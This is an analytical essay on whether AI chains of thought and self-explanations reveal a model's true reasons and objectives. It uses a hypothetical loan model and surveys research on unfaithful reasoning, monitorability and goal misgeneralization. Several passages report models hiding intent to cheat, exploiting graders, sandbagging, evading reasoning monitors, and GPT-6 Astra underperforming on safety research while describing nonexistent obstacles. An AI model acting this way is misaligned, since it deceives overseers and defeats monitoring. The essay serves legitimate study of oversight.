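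The remaining premise is that a model's stated reasoning can differ from its computation because of the kind of network that language models use. The network computes along many paths at once, whereas text presents steps one at a time. It also often has several routes to the same answer, so a model that has written "144 = 12 × 12" may still give 12 as the square root of 144 after a researcher deletes that line. Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation, and that people should not rely on one without causal tests. They do not object to people using it to communicate.

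The premise about the network is the weakest, because a short account of a parallel process can still be true. If debts and prose both pushed the roofer's application towards refusal, the letter could name both, even if the network processed them at the same time. Parallel computation explains why the letter cannot be a complete record, but not why it leaves out the prose in particular. Training rewards seem a better explanation for that omission. The deletion test has a similar weakness, since a model that can recover a missing step by another route may still have used the written one the first time.

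Barez and colleagues concede some of this. They don't require an explanation to match the computation piece by piece, and they accept that some of the evidence comes from small models and that on hard tasks the text may be part of the computation. But their practical advice depends mainly on evidence that unfaithful reasoning is common and hard to recognise from the text, which holds up even if better training could eventually fix the problem.

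### People do this too

A lender might reply that its human loan officers are no better. Barez and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article *Telling More Than We Can Know* as showing that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own decisions. For example, someone might give sensible reasons for choosing a product when something in the surroundings had influenced the choice. Psychologists call this confabulation when the person sincerely believes the invented account. Barez and colleagues also mention patients whose brain hemispheres had been disconnected. These patients would explain actions that one hemisphere had started, even though the other hemisphere, which controls speech, had no access to the real cause.

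The comparison with human confabulation fits an explanation that a model writes after its answer, such as Claude's account of the sum. It fits a chain of thought less well, because the model writes that before the answer and may use it to reach the answer. Models learn to explain themselves from text that people wrote, including many confabulations, so a model might produce similar explanations without sharing whatever causes people to confabulate.

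Models are also easier to test than people. An auditor can give a model the same application thousands of times, with better or worse prose, and can alter its activations along the way. Nobody can return a loan officer to the exact state he was in when he made a decision and repeat it with a better-written application. A lender with 20 loan officers would probably also get a variety of mistaken explanations, some of which colleagues would notice, whereas if one model decides every case, the same omission can run through every letter. People's poor record of explaining their own decisions is therefore a good reason to distrust self-explanations in general, but it doesn't excuse a lender for failing to test its model when it could have.

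### Omission, rationalisation and concealment

The roofer's letter could have been misleading in different ways. It was an omission if his debts counted against him but the letter left out the prose, which counted more. If the prose settled the matter and the model then generated a respectable reason, the letter was a rationalisation. Deliberate concealment would require the model to represent both the influence of the prose and some disadvantage in admitting it, and to leave the prose out of the letter because of that disadvantage. Concealment can occur together with omission or rationalisation, since it concerns why the true reason is missing.

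All of these would produce the same letter, and in each case better prose could have changed the decision. An auditor would need other tests to tell them apart.

| Test | Omission | Rationalisation | Deliberate concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the written reasoning about debts and let the model continue | The decision may change | The decision stays the same | Either result is possible |
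| Change whether disclosure appears to carry a cost | Little effect | Little effect | The model may name the prose when it seems safe |
| Trace and alter the activations | Debts and prose both affect the decision | The decision affects the choice of reasons | Suppressing the representation of the cost brings the prose into the letter |

None of these tests is conclusive alone. A decision can stay the same when the reasoning is changed because the model has another way to reach it, which would make an omission look like a rationalisation. In Mehta's experiments, which bear on the second test, telling models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning barely changed how often they reported hints. This is some evidence that concealment is not the usual reason models leave hints out, but it is limited because a model that had learned to stay silent in all circumstances would behave the same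 way.

Training can produce that kind of silence. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit known biases in the systems that score models' responses. The training also penalised the model for mentioning those biases, and the model did not reveal its motives when asked. This silence may or may not have been deliberate in the sense used here, because the penalty might have taught the model to hide a motive or might just have made certain words less likely. An auditor could see from the training record that silence had been rewarded, but she would need the activations to find out what the model had learned.

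Reading a model's internal states already works better than reading its text for the simpler task of spotting unfaithful reasoning. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on how a model's activations develop while it writes. The detector's balanced accuracy averaged about 0.74 across five question sets and two models, where guessing would score 0.5. On one of those models, a language model that judged only the text averaged about 0.58. The detector needs examples already labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and it does not distinguish omission from rationalisation or concealment. An auditor could use it to choose which of the lender's letters to examine, and then rerun those applications with the prose changed.

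## When does stated reasoning give reliable information?

Most of the hints that models followed without mentioning were easy to follow. A model doesn't need to write out any reasoning to act on a sentence saying that a professor favours answer C, and it may not need to write much to assess a short loan form. The argument for relying on stated reasoning applies to harder tasks, which a model can't finish without writing down intermediate results.

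### Tasks that need working

The layers of a language model run in a fixed order, and no layer can send a result back to an earlier one. Suppose a model has 100 layers and, for simplicity, that each can do one step of a calculation in which every step depends on the one before. The model can then do 100 steps before it writes its next token. Step 101 needs another run through the layers, and the model can only get the result of step 100 back to the first layer by writing something down. A calculation of 300 steps takes three runs, so the model has to write at least two tokens of working before its answer.

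In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base their case for reading models' reasoning on this limit. The paper has about 40 authors, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several research institutes. They argue that transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all leading language models, must use the chain of thought as working memory once a task is hard enough, and that people can by default understand what the models write there. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, but Korbak and colleagues attribute the readability to training, because models learn from human text first and so tend to keep using words in the ordinary way.

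The architecture alone doesn't guarantee much. In the example, two tokens would be enough, which is too few to learn much from. Current models usually write far more than the minimum on hard problems, presumably because a single token holds so little, but this could change. Korbak and colleagues also warn that a model might put harmless reasoning in the text and do the incriminating reasoning in its activations.

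"Chain of Thought Monitorability" distinguishes between tasks where a model needs to write out its reasoning and tasks where it only tends to. A model may write out its reasoning on an easy task because it learned to, even though it could have answered immediately. Reading that reasoning can still reveal misbehaviour, but reasoning that looks innocent is weak evidence that the model didn't misbehave.

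The way developers train reasoning models also gives some reason to rely on the chain of thought. Developers usually reward only the final answer, so the reasoning can contain things that would lower the model's reward if they appeared in the answer. According to Korbak and colleagues, models that exploit flaws in their tests often write explicitly that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and automated monitors with access to the reasoning can detect more of these exploits than monitors with access only to the models' actions. On this view, a regulator who could have either the chain of thought or the explanation given in the answer, but not both, should ask for the chain of thought.

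### Harder hints

Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still leave a hint out of their stated reasoning when following it takes work. Dhoot (2026) describes the design in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, which repeats the experiment. A simple hint gives the answer directly. A complex hint might number the letters from A = 0 and give the answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4. This is the remainder when 23 + 3 is divided by 4, which is 2, so the hint points to C. The Gemini models that Emmons and colleagues tested often followed simple hints without saying so. They chose the answer a complex hint pointed to hardly more often than without the hint, and when they did follow one, they wrote out the arithmetic in their reasoning.

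Dhoot found the same pattern in 11 models from six families. Simple hints raised the rate of unacknowledged hint-following by 3 to 38 percentage points over the rate without a hint, depending on the model. Complex hints raised it by 5 points at most. Dhoot points out that these results don't settle how models are disposed to behave. Models may ignore complex hints because they can't decode them or because they are less inclined to act unfaithfully when they have to reason, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

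A further experiment measured how much each model needed written working to decode five kinds of puzzle. With working, nearly every model could decode nearly all of them. Without it, results varied by model. Most could not multiply numbers of several digits, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could. So no single list of tasks would be hard enough for every model. Surprisingly, models that could have followed a hint silently usually didn't. They concealed it in fewer than 30% of cases for every combination of model and puzzle. Dhoot welcomes this openness but considers it fragile, because it is a habit that training against monitors could remove.

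The largest test of the necessity argument is METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR, which evaluates AI models, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B maths problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers that were hard to guess, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. One clue, an invented record of a software change, gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and estimated how confident each model was of each clue's meaning when it had to respond immediately.

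METR then looked at 21,272 responses in which the clue was too hard to use without written working. Only three were plausible cases of the model neither showing the steps nor mentioning the clue, and METR thinks it may have mislabelled those.

This result is remarkable, but METR used a more relaxed standard than the hint test. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, asks what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The text is false about where the numbers came from, but it passes because it shows every step. When METR checked only whether the models mentioned the clue, they often failed, even with complex clues. METR also had to use a somewhat unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. That prompt may have made the models disclose the clues more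 than they normally would.

The roofer's application probably isn't hard in the relevant sense, and neither are many decisions in hiring, credit and public benefits, where the law most often requires an explanation. Korbak and colleagues were concerned with other dangers, such as sabotage by an AI system that has to plan ahead and avoid detection, and their argument fits those much better.

### Unfaithful but still revealing

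METR's study also tested whether a model's use of a clue could be detected from its reasoning, which matters more to an auditor than whether the reasoning is faithful. OpenAI's o3 read each maths problem and the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judged whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the responses that relied on a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. For clues so simple that the models never needed working to understand them, it caught 99% on average, even though the models often failed to mention those clues.

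The property o3 was exploiting is called monitorability, which is whether a reader can work out a particular fact about what the model did or will do. Researchers can check the reader's conclusion against a known answer. Faithfulness, by contrast, is about how the text compares with the computation that produced the answer, which nobody can observe directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) presents monitorability as a concrete alternative to faithfulness and measures two parts of it, legibility (how easily a reader can follow the text) and coverage (how much of the reasoning behind the answer the text contains).

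An explanation can have either of the two qualities without the other. The lender's model might never mention prose but become vague about debts whenever prose decided the case, and a monitor could learn to recognise the vagueness. An auditor would learn nothing from a faithful text written in a private shorthand.

There are reasons to expect worse results from loans than from METR's maths problems. The models couldn't solve the problems that came with clues unaided, but they could at least sometimes solve the ones without clues. A derivation that breaks down and then arrives at the right number is suspicious whatever else it contains, whereas a loan refusal that cites the roofer's debts has no such break.

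Even with METR's error rates, most of the monitor's flags could be wrong when a lender uses it. If the lender made 100,000 decisions and prose had changed the outcome of 1,000 of them, the monitor would catch about 993. It would also wrongly flag 3.8% of the other 99,000, or 3,762, so only about one flag in five would be right. An auditor could tolerate that, because she can rerun the flagged applications with better prose. But the monitor would be no use to the roofer, who wants to know about one decision.

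### Predicting the next decision

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to the lender's case. Its premise is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The model under test reads a short profile, for example of an employee who may be about to resign, and gives a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. Five other language models then predict the model's answer to a second profile from the same data that differs in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it.

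If $a_0$ is the accuracy of the guesses without the explanation and $a_1$ the accuracy with it, the measure is

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. (NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain.) If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the explanation has corrected 5 of the 20 points that were wrong, and the score is 25%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering resignations, disease, income, marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. The result also held when they used the models' reasoning instead of the explanations written for users. They cite similar positive findings in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), whose experiment used people as well as language models.

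This is good evidence against dismissing self-explanations altogether. It is less clear how much of their benefit comes from knowledge that only the model has. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and the scores fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. Across the five families, the replacement explanations kept between 88% and 95% of the benefit. The remaining difference was consistent, which suggests some self-knowledge. But most of the benefit seems to come from any competent account of why a model might have given that answer, perhaps because the models weigh ordinary facts in similar ways.

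The method would therefore be least likely to show an unusual preference. Mayne and colleagues used a template to turn each record into text, so every profile in a dataset had the same style, and qualities like the clumsiness of the roofer's sentences could not vary. A lender would need to add pairs of profiles that differed in their prose.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were also highly misleading, meaning that all five guessers got the second case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it carried on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Such cases did not generally centre on protected traits. In the income data, changes to education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes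 to sex, race and age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting their criteria into words. They also stress that their measure is an average, so an individual could still receive a misleading letter.

### Training the reasons to look right

All of this evidence comes from models whose developers mostly did not train the reasoning to look a particular way. When Baker and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for reasoning that looked acceptable, it learned to hide its intent to cheat and continued to cheat. This reward depended only on what the text revealed, so the model could earn it by leaving the intention out of the text while still acting on it.

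The pressure needn't be deliberate. Korbak and colleagues list several ways it can arise indirectly. Training only the final answers to please readers may change the reasoning too, since the same weights usually produce both. If the people who rate a model's answers can see its reasoning, their opinion of the reasoning may affect the ratings. And if developers use the reasoning to find cheating and fix what they find, over many rounds of training they may end up with models whose cheating doesn't show in their reasoning.

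In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training models it later released: GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI found no clear fall in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still aims to avoid grading reasoning in this kind of training. An outside reviewer judged in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the incident would otherwise have caused. A limited amount of grading may therefore do little damage, but OpenAI expects monitorability to degrade with enough pressure, and it is not known how much is too much.

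A duty to explain decisions can therefore make a model's reasoning less informative. A lender that must give reasons will probably train its model towards ones that applicants, regulators and its own lawyers will accept, which means citing debts and not prose. Little is lost in the letters themselves, which were never very informative. The greater loss is in the reasoning behind them, which might have mentioned the prose if the model had been rewarded only for correct decisions. A duty to show applicants the reasoning itself would apply the pressure directly. Korbak and colleagues considered recommending that developers make chains of thought visible to users, but made no recommendation either way, because visibility could create pressure to make the reasoning "look safe" and avoid legal and reputational trouble.

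Nobody has tested whether a legal duty has this effect, and the argument depends on what the lender rewards. In principle, the lender could reward explanations for being true. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a test like the one Mayne and colleagues devised. One of its prompts tells the model that a simulator will read its reasoning and then predict its answer to a changed version of the question. A pleasant but false reason would do badly on such a test, provided the changed questions varied the factor that actually influenced the answer.

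The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, acknowledges in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that supervising a model's reasoning could be right even if the reasoning becomes harder to monitor, because it might make the model safer. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this too. But it is a poor trade for a regulator who wants to know what a system is optimising for, since she would have to take the improvement in safety on trust.

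### GPT-6 Astra

Until the spring of 2026, the available measurements of controllability were reassuring. Controllability is how often a model can alter its reasoning text on instruction, for example by answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome". A model that can't do this when asked probably can't disguise its reasoning either, so a low score is good for monitoring. OpenAI reported in March that no current frontier model it had tested scored above 15.4%. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.3% on long reasoning texts, and the kind of reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models lowered scores by more than a factor of ten.

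GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reversed the trend. The main figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, and include results from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning altered as instructed, texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
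| Reasoning altered as instructed (AISI) | not given | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved without written reasoning (AISI) | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The last row bears directly on the necessity argument. It gives the length of competition problem, apparently measured in human working time, that a model solves half the time when it must answer immediately. Astra can do reasoning in its activations that earlier models had to write down, so fewer tasks now require it to write out its reasoning. AISI cautions that the figure may be too high if Astra met some of the problems in training. AISI also had little time for testing and made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

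In OpenAI's own tests, monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol across most lengths of text, largely because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length, but it remained in a few settings, one of which resembles the roofer's case. When a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion. However, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a person who saw only the answers would have been better informed with Astra than with Sol.

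OpenAI also tested the models by telling them to do badly on purpose and conceal it. A monitor reading the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's attempts on one set of questions and fewer than 11% of Astra's. But when OpenAI gave Astra hidden maths tasks that it could solve only with written working, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected every one. The necessity argument therefore held for the newest model when the tasks were hard enough for it. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need no written reasoning. That is less reassuring now that Astra can do so many more of these tasks.

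OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that most of these findings come from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. A lender's model would not be told to evade monitoring, so the shorter reasoning, which appeared without any instruction, is the more relevant change for the lender.

### Why it happened

Critics blamed the architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", also known as looped transformers. Such a model passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. In the earlier example, two passes would let the 100-layer model do 200 steps without writing anything. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's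 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that Astra used the method. Both men had warned, in the paper they wrote with Korbak and colleagues, that new architectures could end the need to reason in text.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, doubts that looping poses a special problem for written reasoning. Reusing layers adds computation before the next token, just as extra ordinary layers would, and does not by itself suppress the written reasoning. A looped model may need fewer written steps, but so may a larger model without loops. This seems right, but it means the worry applies to any increase in how much a model can compute between tokens, and developers have strong commercial reasons to keep increasing that.

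OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for the rise in controllability. It is also fairly confident that nobody had been directly grading the reasoning to any significant extent. Controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, although the same kind of training had lowered it in the models studied in March, and it rose alongside the model's ability to answer without written reasoning. OpenAI does not rule out that the architecture contributed to that ability, so its denial is incomplete. Outsiders can't check this without knowing the design, which is why Redwood Research has proposed that third parties verify how much step-by-step computation companies' models can do without showing it in their written reasoning.

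A November 2026 OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to Astra linked the loss of transparency to architecture, training methods, growing capability and the wish to save computing power, according to Inc. Russia. The study also found that, in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, so OpenAI's researchers treat controllability as an indirect sign of risk, not as proof of deceit.

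OpenAI had found earlier that a fairly small model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model with short reasoning. The small model is easier to monitor, but its long reasoning uses more computing power, so it costs more and takes longer. A lender with a million applications to process would be paying extra for text that its customers never see, and most lenders wouldn't do that unless required to.

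The trend has continued since. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does.

### Symptoms and confessions

Even so, Astra's reasoning helped OpenAI investigate a fault that the model's reports to its users had concealed. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the report OpenAI published on 4 November. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that Astra made little progress on AI safety research, dropped workable solutions and described technical obstacles that did not exist. To test this, OpenAI wrote pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one task look like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. Astra met 10% of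 the hidden scoring criteria on the safety versions and 16% on the others.

OpenAI then used the reasoning to look for the cause. When it left out the cases in which Astra openly refused, the gap fell from 6 points to 5. Leaving out those in which Astra's reasoning stated an intention to secretly hold back help reduced the gap only to 4.7. But when OpenAI also left out every case in which the reasoning contained even a passing ethical doubt, the gap fell to 0.75 points.

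A monitor that searched for confessions would therefore have accounted for very little of the problem. Most of it was accounted for by brief doubts that explained nothing by themselves. The doubts may not have caused the poor work, since something else about those cases could have led to both. They still gave the investigators somewhere to look, but they were informative only when OpenAI compared many cases. An auditor might do the same with the lender's files by checking whether passing remarks about applicants' writing are more common among the refusals.

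OpenAI thinks the most likely explanation is that Astra had become overcautious about safety research. It found no evidence in a large body of reasoning records that the model was strategically obstructing the research or hiding its abilities, but it could not rule out motives that Astra never wrote down.

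## Would a true explanation of one decision identify the objective?

Even a refusal letter that accurately explains the decision can leave a regulator unsure what the system is optimising for, because lenders with different objectives can refuse the same person for the same reason.

In a new example, two lenders correctly estimate each applicant's chance of default, and each loses £6,000 when a borrower defaults. The cautious lender approves anyone whose chance of default is below 10%, while the profit-seeking lender approves anyone on whom it expects to make money.

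Ana has a 20% chance of default and would bring in £1,000 if she repaid. The cautious lender refuses her because 20% is over its limit. The profit-seeking lender weights each outcome by its probability and gets

$$0.8 \times 1{,}000 - 0.2 \times 6{,}000 = -400,$$

so it refuses her too. Both can truthfully write that her chance of default was too high.

Ben has only a 5% chance of default, but if he repays, he will do so early and bring in just £200. The cautious lender approves him. The profit-seeking lender refuses him because its expected loss from default, £300, exceeds its expected gain from repayment, £190.

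The regulator could learn more from Ben's refusal than from Ana's. If the lender writes to Ben that he would repay too soon to be worth lending to, the regulator can rule out the cautious rule immediately. But the lender could instead write, also truthfully, that it would have approved him if his chance of default had been below 3.2%, which would make it look exceptionally careful even though its real objection is to early repayment.

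A complete explanation would reveal the profit-seeking lender's objective even in Ana's case. The lender would have approved her at the same risk if she had been worth more than £1,500 to it, so her value was also a cause of the refusal. A letter that set out the lender's whole rule would show this. But American credit law requires the principal reasons for a decision and the EU's AI Act requires its main elements, and neither clearly obliges a lender to state its rule.

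### What a number adds

A numerical counterfactual tells the regulator more than a reason does. For the profit-seeking lender, an applicant who would bring in $g$ pounds breaks even when her chance of default is

$$p^* = \frac{g}{g + 6{,}000}.$$

For Ana that is 1,000 divided by 7,000, or about 14.3%. So the cautious lender would tell her to get below 10% and the profit-seeking lender below 14.3%, although their reasons were identical.

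Even so, a 14.3% limit fits more than one objective. A third lender might apply a fixed limit of 14.3% regardless of how much each borrower would bring in. To rule that out, the regulator needs a second letter, preferably to an applicant who would bring in a different amount. For an applicant who would bring in £2,000, the profit-seeking lender's limit rises to 25%, while the fixed limit stays at 14.3%.

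Real letters would be harder to use because they would describe the change in terms of debts or income, which are the facts on the form. The regulator would then have to work out what chance of default the model assigned to each version of the application.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the rewards for which a given policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, would be the best possible one. The basic difficulty is that there are usually many. They always include a reward of zero for everything, because every policy then does equally well. Ng and Russell therefore added rules of thumb for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring a reward under which the observed policy beats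 the alternatives by as much as possible.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. The profit-seeking lender would approve the same people if all its gains and losses doubled. Amin and Singh called this representational unidentifiability. They distinguished it from experimental unidentifiability, in which two rewards fit everything the observer has seen but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Ana's refusal is an example of this kind.

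More data of the same kind may not help identify the objective. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses several kinds of evidence about rewards, including demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action. It shows that several rewards can often fit the evidence equally well, even with infinite data, and that the kind of data determines which rewards an observer can tell apart.

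Observing a system's decisions in different circumstances can make its objective much easier to identify. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved that an observer can recover a reward, up to a constant, from behaviour in sufficiently different environments. Suppose an insurer starts covering half of every default, reducing the loss to £3,000. The profit-seeking lender's limit for someone like Ana rises from 14.3% to 25%, while the cautious lender's stays at 10%. The proof assumes that the agent pursues the same reward in each environment and deviates from the best policy in a particular mathematical way. A lender that retrained its model after the insurance deal would break the first assumption, and nobody knows whether a language model meets the second.

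### An agent that makes mistakes

Both lenders estimated default risk correctly, and the problem gets worse if the regulator can't assume that. Suppose the cautious lender's model estimates a true default risk of 14.3% as 10%. That lender would then make the same decisions about every applicant worth £1,000 as a profit-seeking lender with accurate estimates.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem remains even when the observer knows the agent's policy perfectly. They described an agent as a reward combined with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases and errors. Every possible reward fits the policy when combined with some planner, because the planner can ignore the reward and do whatever the agent in fact does.

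Choosing the simplest account would not exclude such contrivances. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner, and found that it favours them. An account in which the agent just wants to do whatever it does needs little more than a copy of the behaviour, so it is about as short as any account can be. A sensible account has to specify a goal and also the ways in which the agent falls short of it, a point they support with evidence about human biases but do not prove. Choosing by simplicity also can't separate a reward from its opposite. A lender that seeks profit and chooses well behaves exactly like one that seeks losses and always chooses the worst option for that purpose, and the two descriptions are about equally long.

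Any regulator would reject the second description, but she would do so because of her background beliefs rather than the lender's decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann, writing about human preferences, call such beliefs normative assumptions and think people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want. For a trained model, the training record can supply some of these assumptions. If training rewarded correct predictions of repayment, it would be bizarre for the resulting model to have secretly optimised for defaults and failed every time. The record is less helpful for the model that refused the roofer, because selecting good payers and selecting fluent writers both scored well on the old loans.

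### The coin at the end of the level

The classic demonstration that training can leave this open is several years old and used small networks that played video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs from left to right past monsters and obstacles. The agent was rewarded only for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

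A true explanation of any one jump in training would have been that the agent jumped over a monster between it and the right-hand end. That explanation fits whether the agent's objective was to get the coin, reach the wall or go right.

Moving the coin ruled out the first of these. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to separate the other two. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so "go right" predicted its behaviour better than "go to the wall". Yet the part of this small system that estimated how well the game was going gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chose the agent's moves.

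A simple success rate would have hidden much of this, because the coin is often on the way and an agent can get it without pursuing it. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later version of the experiment, in which the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

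Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that it was enough to vary the coin's position within the last fifth of the level. A small number of cases in which the candidate goals call for different actions can therefore separate those goals in training, which no number of ordinary levels can do. These experiments prove that the problem is possible, but they don't show how common it is in today's language models.

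### Whether there is an objective to find

Each agent discussed so far has had an objective, even if nobody could identify it. The model that refused the roofer might instead have a collection of habits that no single objective describes well.

A maze-solving network from the same research seems to be an intermediate case. In training, it was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) put the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes and examined where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It chose the cheese in 71.4% of them. The researchers could predict its choice 82.4% of the time from only three distances, such as how far away the cheese was. They conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines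 which one.

One could also say that the network has a single goal, which gives some weight to both cheese and corners and discounts each by distance. The decisions alone may fit both descriptions equally well, and both predict the network will turn towards nearby cheese. But the description matters if someone has to report "the objective" in one line, because "it seeks cheese" would be wrong in more than a quarter of those mazes.

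Language models show stray tendencies of this kind even when the prompt gives them a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through small grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change its performance, as one would expect if it was heading for the goal. But when the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Perhaps it had learned from its training text that keys in games are worth having.

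The prompt can also change a model's apparent priorities. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) compares how people and models balance being informative against being kind. Instructions to pursue one aim or the other shifted this balance much more in models than in people. The lender's model could therefore have different priorities under the lender's prompt and a regulator's.

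A more radical doubt is that some decisions follow no objective at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into bias, the part that is the same each time, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They call the share due to variance error-incoherence. Suppose two loan models each wrongly refuse 30% of good applicants. The first always refuses the same 30%, so all its error is bias. The second approves every good applicant with a probability of 70%. Counting a refusal as 0 and an approval as 1, its squared error splits into

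$$\underbrace{0.30}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-0.7)^2}_{\text{bias}^2\,=\,0.09} + \underbrace{0.7\times 0.3}_{\text{variance}\,=\,0.21},$$

so 70% of its error is incoherent. A true explanation to someone the second model refused would be that she was unlucky.

Across exam questions, programming tasks and safety tests, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, their failures will probably not serve any stable goal.

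That is some reason to doubt simple accounts of hidden objectives, but a loan decision is short, and Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where they believed the training objective was sound. Where the objective is badly specified, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. The hypothetical lender's reward is badly specified because it counts a default in month thirty as a success. A system can also have a goal and still make scattered errors, as a beginner at darts does.

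### The case for attributing goals anyway

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people may treat a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so is the best way to predict its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take the same pragmatic view that a system has a goal to the extent that someone can predict its behaviour by assuming it does. They accept that attributing different goals to a system may predict its behaviour equally well, with no deeper fact about which attribution is correct.

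Philosophers disagree about whether a system really is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system is at least good evidence that it is an agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the stance as a method that implies nothing about a system's real nature. A regulator doesn't need to settle this. If "selects fluent writers" correctly predicts whom the lender will refuse next month, she can act on it whether or not the model is an agent.

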